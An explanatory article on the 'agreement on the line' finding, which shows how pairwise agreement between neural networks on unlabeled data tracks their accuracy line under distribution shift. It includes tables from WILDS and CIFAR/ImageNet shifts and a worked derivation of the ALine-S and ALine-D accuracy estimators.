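# Agreement on the line: estimating out-of-distribution accuracy without labels

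## Distribution shift, the accuracy line and the missing labels

Agreement on the line is an empirical regularity in neural networks that lets researchers estimate a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar data without having the correct answers. A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs, such as photographs, into categories from examples labeled with the correct category. Developers usually measure its accuracy on labeled examples held out of training, and the result holds for further inputs from the same source. In use, the inputs often come from a different source, a change called a distribution shift. Accuracy then tends to drop, and measuring the drop directly requires labeling a sample of the new inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported that under many such shifts, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer follows nearly the same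 straight line as their accuracy, which offers a way to estimate the drop from unlabeled inputs. This result builds on a 2021 finding about accuracy alone.

### A classifier in a new hospital

Pathologists examine lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients under the microscope to see whether the cancer has spread. Camelyon17 is a set of images of such tissue from five hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes it as one of ten datasets in a benchmark of distribution shifts that arise in practice. In this benchmark, a classifier predicts whether a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, cut from a slide image, contains tumor tissue.

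Networks trained on patches from three of the hospitals were right 93.2% of the time on average on new patches from those hospitals, but only 70.3% of the time on patches from a hospital outside the training set. Half of the patches contain tumor, so guessing would score 50%, and at the new hospital the networks lost more than half of their lead over guessing. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar images suggests that staining is the main difference between them. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a developer who trained another network could not reliably estimate its accuracy there by subtracting 23 points from its accuracy at the original hospitals.

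The new hospital has plenty of images but lacks pathologists with time to mark the tumors. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, collected 600,030 unlabeled patches from it, about twice the number of labeled patches in the training set. Wildlife monitoring has the same imbalance. Ecologists run hundreds of thousands of motion-triggered cameras, and people have labeled the pictures from only a small fraction of them. But unlabeled data is not always available. Sagawa and colleagues left out RxRx1, a WILDS dataset of cell images, because laboratories doing that task typically have no unlabeled data.

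### Terms and the probit scale

*In-distribution* (ID) data comes from the same source as the training data. In the example, the ID data is the further patches from the three training hospitals. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data comes from a related but different source on which someone wants to use the model, which in the example is the new hospital.

For a classifier h, an input x and its correct label y, accuracy and agreement are

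Acc(h) = E[1{h(x) = y}]

Agr(h, h′) = E[1{h(x) = h′(x)}]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the data. Accuracy is thus the share of inputs that one model gets right, and agreement is the share on which two models give the same prediction. The label y appears only in the first formula, so anyone can count agreement on patches that no pathologist has looked at. Two models can of course agree on a wrong answer. Agreement equals a model's accuracy for certain only when the other model is perfect.

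Researchers usually plot these quantities on the *probit scale*. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. The probit transform Φ⁻¹ is the inverse and converts a rate to a z. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The two hospital scores, 70.3% and 93.2%, become 0.53 and 1.49. Equal steps in percentage points are unequal in probits, so going from 50% to 55% adds 0.13, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.36. The transform is used because probits have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can continue indefinitely, while a straight line in percentages has to stop at 0 or 100.

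A straight line through a cloud of models then has the form

Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD) = slope × Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + intercept

and R² measures how well it fits. R² is the share of the variation in the vertical direction that the line explains, and a value of 1 means that every point lies on the line.

### The datasets

A handful of test sets recur throughout this literature.

- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are new test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Two teams built them by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could.
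- CIFAR-10-C consists of the CIFAR-10 test images after artificial corruption, in 19 types (fog, snow, motion blur, Gaussian noise and so on) with five levels of severity each.
- ImageNetV2 is a re-creation of the test set of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in about 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-C applies corruptions like those of CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet pictures.
- fMoW, from WILDS, contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD test images from 2016 to 2018.
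- Camelyon17, also from WILDS, is the tumor task above, with a shift between hospitals.
- iWildCam, from WILDS, contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, and the OOD photographs come from cameras outside the training set. Its usual score is macro F1, which counts rare species as heavily as common ones.
- RxRx1, from WILDS, contains microscope images of cells. The classifier has to name which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received, and the shift lies between batches of experiments.

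### The accuracy line

Classical theory bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two data distributions. The resulting range for OOD accuracy is narrow only when the distributions are nearly the same, so the theory gives little help in predicting OOD accuracy closely. But when researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks, they found that their models all scored lower on the new test sets and that the new scores were almost a linear function of the old ones.

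In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far this pattern extends. They trained many models on the same ID data, varying the architecture, random seed, optimization algorithm and amount of training data. They scored every model on an ID and an OOD test set and plotted each model as a point, with its ID score on the x-axis and its OOD score on the y-axis, both on the probit scale. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many of them on models partway through training. The models ranged from convolutional networks and vision transformers to methods that predate deep learning, such as logistic regression, nearest neighbors and random forests.

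| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects | YCB-Objects, new textures | 0.975 | 39 |
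| fMoW | fMoW, later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, networks pretrained on ImageNet | iWildCam, new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | iWildCam, new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

CINIC-10 and STL-10 share most or all of their classes with CIFAR-10 but take their images from ImageNet. YCB-Objects is a different kind of task, in which a network estimates the position and orientation of an object in a rendered image.

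Across many models, OOD accuracy is close to a linear function of ID accuracy on the probit scale, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. The probit scale improved the linear fit on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, where R² was 0.98 in plain percentages and rounded to 1.0 in probits.

The line does not run along the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal. For CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues later fitted a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. A network with 95% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, and 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 is 1.169, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 87.9%. The same calculation gives 80.6% for a network with 90% ID accuracy. The weaker network therefore loses more accuracy, 9.4 points against 7.1, even though both networks are exactly on the line.

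Miller and colleagues also tried to move models off the line, and mostly failed. They tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data, trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 as small as 1,000 of its 50,000 images, and varied learning rates, network depth and regularization (penalties that keep a model simple). These changes moved models along the line without shifting it, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2. A half-trained network is therefore as useful as a good one for locating the line, and the fit benefits from including both, because models of equal accuracy would cluster at one point and leave the slope undetermined.

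The iWildCam rows are less reliable than the others. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, so each model's score is uncertain. R² also depends on which models are included, as well as on the shift, and networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks that were not. Baek and colleagues measured an R² of 0.738 for networks from the same collection and classified iWildCam as a shift without a line.

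### Shifts without a clear line

On Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of 0.40. Averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39, so randomness in training did not explain the scatter. With ImageNet-pretrained networks, R² was only 0.05. When the colors of the training patches were randomly altered to imitate differences in staining, R² was 0.77, and 0.95 after averaging over runs. But every model trained with altered colors had fairly high ID accuracy, so Miller and colleagues could not tell whether weaker models would have followed the same line.

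Artificial corruptions gave mixed results (the table includes fog and brightness). Gaussian noise was among the worst of the 19 corruptions, with an R² of 0.44, and several others showed no linear trend. The same corruptions produced stronger linear trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Miller and colleagues did not explain why, though they traced part of the noise result to the way noise changes the statistical spread of the images.

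A flawed ID test set can also weaken the linear relation between ID and OOD scores. The cameras of iWildCam take pictures in bursts, and an early version of the dataset split pictures from the same burst between the training set and the ID test set. ID scores therefore partly reflected how well models recognized near-duplicates. Fine-tuned networks clustered at high ID scores while their OOD scores varied widely, so the points formed a nearly vertical streak. The OOD test set used new cameras in both this version and the later one, so the problem lay in the ID test set.

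### Effective robustness

The line also changed what counts as a robust model. A model's *effective robustness* is how far its OOD accuracy exceeds what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. On the ImageNet shifts, two versions of CLIP, a network OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, lay clearly above the line. Most techniques meant to improve robustness had not done this on ImageNetV2 or fMoW.

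A model with more effective robustness is not necessarily better, as a construction by Miller and colleagues shows. Applied to the CIFAR-10 network from above, with 95% ID and 87.9% OOD accuracy, the construction replaces the network's answer with a random class on half of the inputs. Random guessing among ten classes scores 10%, so the mixture scores 52.5% ID and 48.9% OOD. The line predicts only 43.5% OOD for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy, so the altered network has gained more than five points of effective robustness, although it is worse on both test sets. The example also shows that the probit line is a property of the models people ordinarily train and does not follow from the definition of accuracy.

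Researchers still correct for ID accuracy before calling a model robust. In the experiments of *CNS-Bench* (2025), which alter images by continuous degrees, ID and OOD accuracy again rose together, though correlation is a weaker claim than a line with an R² of 0.99. Larger networks lost less accuracy under these changes. Among DeiT3 image networks, however, the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, was −0.358, so size brought no benefit beyond the better ID score. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes the same correction for language models. Because a model that does better in its own domain is likely to do better elsewhere, the study regresses out in-domain performance before comparing results across OOD test sets.

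### Why the line needs labels

Suppose the developer of the tumor classifier has good reason to believe that models' ID accuracy and their accuracy at the new hospital fall on a line. The model with the best ID accuracy is then probably also the best one there, and the developer can choose it without new labels. To estimate from the line whether that model is right 90% or 60% of the time, the developer also needs the slope and intercept. Fitting them requires the OOD accuracy of several models, which takes labeled patches from the new hospital. With those patches, the developer could measure the chosen model's accuracy directly.

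Using the accuracy line from a similar shift is risky. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both careful re-creations of the CIFAR-10 test set, but their lines differ. For CIFAR-10.2, Baek and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, which predicts 83.6% accuracy for a network with 95% ID accuracy, compared with 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1. Shifts between hospitals are unlikely to be more alike than these two.

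Labeling a small sample is an alternative, and it may be the sensible choice for one model at one hospital. With 400 labeled patches and a true accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way if the patches are independent. Patches from the same slide resemble one another, so the real margin is wider. Pathologists would also have to repeat the labeling at every new hospital and after every change in the staining.

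Baek and colleagues point out that checking whether a line exists at all also takes labeled OOD data. fMoW and Camelyon17 are both real shifts from the same benchmark, but Miller and colleagues measured an R² of 0.984 on fMoW and 0.40 on Camelyon17, a difference they could see only with OOD labels. As long as both axes of the plot show accuracy, the 600,030 unlabeled patches don't help to draw the line or to find out whether there is one.

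## The finding that agreement follows the accuracy line

Baek and colleagues plotted agreement instead of accuracy on both axes. Each point represented a pair of neural networks trained on the same ID data, with the pair's ID agreement on the x-axis and its OOD agreement on the y-axis. On many shifts, these points lay close to a straight line that nearly coincided with the accuracy line.

### Drawing the two lines

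Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 shifts and put eight in their main results: CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, ImageNetV2, the fog and snow images of CIFAR-10-C, fMoW, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For every shift except ImageNetV2, they reused neural networks from the collection of Miller and colleagues, with 467 for the CIFAR-10 shifts, 269 for Camelyon17, 161 for fMoW and 157 for iWildCam. The CIFAR-10 networks span more than 30 designs. For ImageNetV2, they used about 50 published networks, most of them from timm, a public library of pretrained image models.

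A set of 467 networks contains 108,811 pairs. To keep the plots legible, Baek and colleagues drew only as many random pairs as there were networks, and the two networks in a pair could have different designs. They applied the probit transform to agreement as well as to accuracy, so the line through the pairs has the same form as the accuracy line:

Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) = slope × Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID) + intercept

The fitted agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. Suppose two networks agree on 92% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is 1.405 in probits. The line gives 0.857 × 1.405 − 0.205 = 0.999, so they should agree on about 84.1% of the CIFAR-10.1 images. The accuracy line gives 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

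### The three properties

Baek and colleagues describe the regularity by three properties:

1. Where the accuracy line is strong, with an R² of at least 0.95, ID and OOD agreement also follow a strong line.
2. Where both lines are strong, they have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where the accuracy line is weak, with an R² of at most 0.75, the agreement line is similarly weak.

| Shift | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Intercept, accuracy | Intercept, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
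|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
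| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

In the first six rows, the R² of agreement is within 0.004 of the R² of accuracy. The accuracy slope ranges from 0.762 on snow to 0.952 on fMoW, and the agreement slope largely varies with it. The two slopes differ by 0.071 on CIFAR-10.2 and by at most 0.036 on the other five shifts.

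None of this follows from the accuracy line alone. Two networks that are each right on 90% of the ID images agree on only 80% of them if they never err on the same image, and on all of them if they make identical mistakes. If both are right on 80.6% of the CIFAR-10.1 images, as the accuracy line predicts, their agreement there could be anywhere from 61.2% to 100%. Whether agreement follows the accuracy line therefore depends on how much the networks' errors overlap and how that overlap changes under the shift.

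Agreement can follow the same line as accuracy without being equal to it. Baek and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, agree on ID data about as often as they are right. Their own pairs mix designs and training settings. In a random sample of 468 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, most had a gap between agreement and average accuracy, both on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1. But the two gaps were almost exactly proportional on the probit scale. A shared line implies this, because subtracting the agreement equation from the accuracy equation cancels the intercept and leaves the slope.

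Pairs of poor networks fell on the same agreement line as pairs of better ones, although agreement was closer to accuracy in the better pairs. Pairs of checkpoints, which are saved copies of one network at different stages of training, also fell on this line. Baek and colleagues trained a single network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved a checkpoint every five passes. The checkpoints' agreement line matched the slope and intercept of their accuracy line on CIFAR-10.1.

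### How close the lines are

Small differences in probits can amount to several percentage points of accuracy. For each of the six shifts with strong lines, the next table converts one example network's ID accuracy to OOD accuracy, first with the coefficients of the accuracy line and then with those of the agreement line.

| Shift | ID accuracy of the example | OOD accuracy by the accuracy line | OOD accuracy by the agreement line |
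|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 95% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 95% | 83.6% | 87.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 80% | 68.7% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 95% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 95% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| fMoW | 60% | 53.1% | 54.8% |

In all six examples the agreement line gives a higher estimate than the accuracy line, so a developer who used it instead would somewhat overestimate OOD accuracy. The error is below one point on three of the shifts and four points on CIFAR-10.2. On fog the two lines cross at an ID accuracy of about 62%, and the agreement line gives the lower estimate for weaker networks.

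Baek and colleagues tested whether the differences in slope between the accuracy and agreement lines could be due to chance. For each of the six shifts, they drew 1,000 random subsets of 10 networks, fitted both lines within each subset, and subtracted the agreement slope from the accuracy slope. They took the 95% confidence interval of these differences. On five shifts the interval contained zero, so the test does not reject equal slopes there. On CIFAR-10.2 it ran from −0.120 to −0.030, so the agreement line there is steeper by more than the variation between subsets can explain.

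This test is lenient because ten networks give only a rough estimate of a slope, which makes the intervals wide. The ImageNetV2 interval, −0.072 to 0.061, is wide enough to include a difference as large as the one that failed the test on CIFAR-10.2. The test also does not compare the intercepts. On fMoW the two slopes are practically identical, and the 1.7-point gap in the table comes almost entirely from the intercepts, which are −0.163 for accuracy and −0.121 for agreement.

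The CIFAR-10.2 failure matters more than one failure in six might suggest, because a developer could not have detected it without OOD labels. The agreement line has an R² of 0.996 there, about the same as on CIFAR-10.1, even though it is four points off on CIFAR-10.2. Still, that gap is small next to the average network's 23-point drop at the new hospital in Camelyon17. "Almost the same slope and intercept" fairly describes the six shifts if "almost" allows for errors of this size.

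### Weak lines

The claim that a weak accuracy line comes with a weak agreement line has less evidence than the other two claims. Only two of the eight main shifts, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, have weak accuracy lines, and none of the eight has an accuracy R² between 0.738 and 0.974. Baek and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 only to sort these eight shifts into weak and strong. Across the further shifts in their appendix, including the other CIFAR-10-C corruptions, they found that the two lines became gradually closer in slope and intercept as R² increased, rather than falling into two classes.

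Baek and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Miller and colleagues that changes the strength of the accuracy line by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or has the same covariance as the images, meaning that neighboring pixels vary together as they do in the pictures. Miller and colleagues had found a stronger accuracy line with the matched noise, and Baek and colleagues found that the agreement line became stronger too.

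The evidence from Camelyon17 and iWildCam is weak in different ways. On Camelyon17 the two slopes are nearly equal, 0.373 and 0.381, but this means little because R² is only about 0.25. On iWildCam both the slope and the R² are much lower for agreement than for accuracy. The choice of networks may have contributed. Of the 157 iWildCam networks, 81 were pretrained on ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues had found that such networks follow a different line on this shift. Baek and colleagues plotted the pretrained networks with the others because they saw the same trend in both groups.

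Developers have good reason to care about this property in particular because, without OOD labels, they can see only the agreement line. A strong agreement line is a useful sign of a strong accuracy line only if weak accuracy lines do not also come with strong agreement lines.

Later measurements support the property on Camelyon17 but show that the R² values for accuracy and agreement can diverge elsewhere. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied networks that update themselves on test inputs, but it also measured unmodified networks for comparison. On Camelyon17, these had an R² of 0.33 for accuracy and 0.15 for agreement. On the Gaussian noise images of CIFAR-10-C, the values depended on the networks' normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Networks without such layers had an R² of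 0.29 for accuracy and 0.71 for agreement, while those with layer normalization, one common type, had 0.56 and 0.86.

In both groups, the agreement line fit much better than the accuracy line. A developer who required an agreement R² of at least 0.95 would still have rejected both groups, but one who accepted 0.85 would have relied on an accuracy line with an R² of 0.56.

### Models other than neural networks

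Miller and colleagues had found that the accuracy line also holds for methods older than deep learning. To see whether the same is true of agreement, Baek and colleagues compared neural networks with six other families of models:

- linear models, such as logistic regression, which add up weighted pixel values
- kernel machines, which compare an input with stored training examples by a similarity function
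- nearest neighbors, which take the class of the most similar training images
- random forests, which let many decision trees vote
- AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote
- random features models, which pass the input through a fixed random transformation and train only a linear classifier on the result

Baek and colleagues measured agreement only between models of the same family. On the fog images of CIFAR-10-C, all families lay on the same accuracy line. Several families also had a straight agreement line, on fog and on other shifts, but only the neural networks' agreement line matched the accuracy line in slope and intercept. Neural networks also had the agreement slope closest to the accuracy slope on CIFAR-10.2 and fMoW. The agreement slope of random features models was also close to the accuracy slope on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

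A straight agreement line is therefore more common than one that matches the accuracy line. A developer who had only random forests could see a straight line, estimate accuracy from it and be wrong, and nothing in the unlabeled data would reveal the error.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyzes random features models with high-dimensional inputs. It derives how disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models differ, is related across two data distributions. Whether disagreement falls on a line depends on how it is defined, the regularization and the number of parameters. Where it does, the line can have a different intercept from the line for the models' error. Lee, Moniri and colleagues also report that the results held beyond the setting of the theory in experiments on real datasets. For the networks that Baek and colleagues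 tested, the two intercepts were close, but on fMoW and ImageNetV2 the difference between them was the main source of the remaining gap.

Baek and colleagues concluded that agreement and accuracy follow matching lines only in neural networks. But the linear models they tested worked directly on pixels, and linear models trained on the features of a large pretrained network later showed the same match.

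### Agreement for answers that are partly right

Counting identical predictions works for classification, where each answer is a class. In reading comprehension, a model answers a question by selecting a stretch of a passage, and two answers can overlap without being identical. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. If the reference answer is "about ten hours" and the model's is "ten hours", the two shares are 1 and 2/3, and F1 is 0.8.

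Baek and colleagues carried agreement over to this score by treating one model's answers as the reference for the other:

Agr_F1(h, h′) = [F1(h, h′) + F1(h′, h)] / 2

Baek and colleagues also measured agreement in F1, which gives partial credit, for 99 question-answering models from an earlier study. The models were trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the OOD questions were about Amazon product reviews. ID and OOD agreement followed a line with an R² of 0.94. They call this line strong, although their threshold for a strong line on the image shifts is 0.95. The result covers one shift in one task, so it shows that the idea can extend to partial credit but not how often it does.

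### Later tests on new models

Kim and colleagues report that the agreement and accuracy lines had matching slopes and intercepts on all the shifts they tested. They used nine kinds of shift and more than 40 network architectures, including vision transformers. This confirms the finding on a wider set of networks, but not independently, because three of the five authors also wrote the original paper.

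Many networks now in use are foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data and then fine-tuned, or trained briefly on a specific task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), also co-written by Baek, tested whether the accuracy and agreement lines still match across several fine-tuned copies of one foundation model. It used the image network CLIP and the language models GPT-2 and OPT, on image classification, text classification and question answering. When the copies started fine-tuning with different random values in their final layers, the two lines had matching slopes and intercepts. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, or in which part of it they received, the agreement line was still straight but lay closer to the diagonal. These copies kept agreeing on OOD inputs even as they got more of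 them wrong.

The original networks had trained from scratch for tens or hundreds of passes through the data, and such details of training had made little difference to them. The same study fine-tuned eleven language models from several families, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and these lay on one accuracy line and one matching agreement line. Linear classifiers on CLIP's features showed neither line on Camelyon17, consistent with the earlier result. Agreement did not reliably predict the OOD accuracy of pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

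*ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, measured how closely the ranking of models by OOD agreement, without a fitted line, matches their ranking by true accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, was 0.979 on RxRx1 and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet classes. A high rank correlation helps a developer choose between models, but the agreement and accuracy lines can still differ in slope and intercept. The study also checked calibration, because earlier theory had explained the equality of agreement and accuracy by assuming that models are well calibrated as a group. Calibration error was far larger on both datasets than on ImageNet, and it was larger on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R, even though agreement ranked models better on RxRx1.

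## How the estimate is computed

Because the two lines nearly coincide, a developer can fit the agreement line and use its slope and intercept in place of the accuracy line's. Baek and colleagues built two estimators this way. ALine-S (S for "simple") estimates a model's OOD accuracy from the fitted agreement line. ALine-D also uses the model's own OOD agreements with the other models.

### The inputs

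Both estimators need the same three inputs:

- Labeled ID validation data that the developer held out of training. The labels serve only to measure each model's ID accuracy.
- Unlabeled OOD data.
- At least three models for the same task, trained on the same ID source. The group of models whose agreements go into the fit is the *model set*.

The calculation uses only the predicted classes, so a developer could include a network that she can query but not inspect. For tasks other than classification, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* defines the estimators using a general score that compares two answers. With F1 as the score, the procedure estimates OOD F1, and with exact match it estimates the share of answers identical to the reference.

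The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has three image classifiers and no OOD labels. She can measure everything in the table except the three OOD accuracies, which she wants to estimate.

| | ID rate | ID probit | OOD rate | OOD probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model 1 | 95% | 1.645 | unknown | unknown |
| Accuracy, model 2 | 92% | 1.405 | unknown | unknown |
| Accuracy, model 3 | 88% | 1.175 | unknown | unknown |
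| Agreement, models 1 and 2 | 93% | 1.476 | 81% | 0.878 |
| Agreement, models 1 and 3 | 89% | 1.227 | 75% | 0.674 |
| Agreement, models 2 and 3 | 87% | 1.126 | 73% | 0.613 |

The results below come from unrounded values, so redoing the arithmetic with the printed figures can change the last digit.

### ALine-S

ALine-S has four steps.

1. Count how often each pair of models agrees on the ID data and on the OOD data. A set of n models has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
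2. Convert all these rates, and each model's ID accuracy, to probits.
3. Fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares. The fit chooses the slope and intercept that minimize the sum, over all pairs, of [Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD) − slope × Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID) − intercept]².
4. Put each model's ID accuracy into the line and convert the result back to a rate:

Acc_OOD ≈ Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID) + intercept)

In the example, the three ID agreements average 1.276 in probits and the three OOD agreements average 0.722. To get the slope, the developer multiplies each pair's ID deviation from the average by its OOD deviation, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared ID deviations. This gives 0.0498 / 0.0647, or 0.770. The intercept is 0.722 − 0.770 × 1.276, or −0.261.

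For model 1, the line gives 0.770 × 1.645 − 0.261 = 1.005, which converts to an OOD accuracy of 84.3%. The same calculation gives 79.4% for model 2 and 74.0% for model 3. The estimated drops in accuracy are 10.7, 12.6 and 14.0 points, with the largest for the weakest model, as on the accuracy lines of real datasets.

The last step of Kim and colleagues' pseudocode multiplies the slope by the ID accuracy itself instead of its probit, which looks like a misprint. Implementing it as printed would give model 1 an OOD accuracy of 68.1%.

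### ALine-D

ALine-S uses the OOD agreements only to fit the line, so two models with the same ID accuracy always get the same estimate, even if one of them disagrees with the other models far more often on the OOD data. ALine-D also takes each model's own OOD agreements into account.

The derivation starts from the accuracy line for two models, h and h′. Adding their two equations and halving the sum gives

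½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h′))] = slope × ½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h′))] + intercept

If the pair's agreement lies on the same line, the intercept can also be written in terms of that agreement:

intercept = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) − slope × Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′))

Substituting this into the first equation eliminates the intercept:

½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_OOD(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_OOD(h, h′)) + slope × {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ID(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ID(h, h′))}

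The left side contains the two unknown OOD accuracies. On the right side, the slope comes from the same fit as in ALine-S, and everything else can be measured without OOD labels. The right side is the pair's OOD agreement plus a correction. The correction is the gap between average accuracy and agreement on the labeled ID data, multiplied by the slope to give the gap expected on the OOD data.

Baek and colleagues checked this correction on their 467 CIFAR-10 networks. For every pair, the corrected agreement was close to the pair's true average OOD accuracy, even when the uncorrected agreement was far from it.

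In the example, the average ID accuracy of models 1 and 2 is 1.525 in probits, which is 0.049 above their ID agreement. Multiplied by the slope, the gap becomes 0.038, and adding it to their OOD agreement of 0.878 gives 0.916. Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the unknown OOD accuracies in probits, the three pairs give

½(w₁ + w₂) = 0.916

½(w₁ + w₃) = 0.816

½(w₂ + w₃) = 0.739

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives w₁ = 0.993. The same method gives w₂ = 0.839 and w₃ = 0.639. Converted back to rates, ALine-D's estimates are 84.0%, 79.9% and 73.8%.

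| | ID accuracy | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Model 2 | 92% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| Model 3 | 88% | 74.0% | 73.8% |

ALine-D and ALine-S both need at least three models. Two models give ALine-D one equation with two unknowns, which determines the average of their accuracies in probits but not the individual values. They give ALine-S only one agreement point, and fitting a line takes at least two. With three models, ALine-D has three equations for three unknowns and exactly one solution. Larger sets have more equations than unknowns, for example 45 equations for ten models. These equations are generally slightly inconsistent, so ALine-D takes the values of w that minimize the sum of the squared discrepancies.

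### What ALine-D adds to ALine-S

The least-squares system has a simple solution when the same pairs go into the line fit and the equations, as they do in the published algorithm. Call the vertical distance of a pair's agreement from the fitted line its residual. For a set of n models, in probits,

ALine-D estimate = ALine-S estimate + 2/(n − 2) × (sum of the residuals of the n − 1 pairs that include the model)

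In the example, the residuals are +0.003 for models 1 and 2, −0.009 for models 1 and 3, and +0.006 for models 2 and 3. The residuals for the two pairs that include model 1 sum to −0.006, and twice that is −0.013, which lowers model 1's estimate from 1.005 to 0.993. If all pairs lay exactly on the line, the two estimators would give the same results.

ALine-D assumes that a model whose OOD agreement with other models is higher than the line predicts is also more accurate than the line predicts. This is plausible if models agree mostly because they are both right. It is less plausible for two near copies of one network, which also agree on their mistakes, so the choice of models matters especially for ALine-D.

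The residuals of a least-squares line sum to zero, so the corrections cancel across the model set, and the average estimate in probits is the same for both estimators. ALine-D can therefore change the models' estimates relative to one another, but it can't correct an agreement line that is too high or too low overall, as on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line lies above the accuracy line.

Once the line is fitted, ALine-S can estimate the OOD accuracy of a model that wasn't used to fit it from that model's ID accuracy alone, whereas ALine-D needs the new model's predictions on the OOD data.

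### Choosing a model

A developer who only wants the model that is most accurate on the new data may not need an estimate, since models on an accuracy line rank the same way on ID and OOD data. Baek and colleagues propose checking the agreement line first and, if the linear fit is strong, picking the model with the highest ID accuracy. In the example, the agreement line has an R² of 0.997, so the developer would pick model 1, although a fit through only three points is weak evidence.

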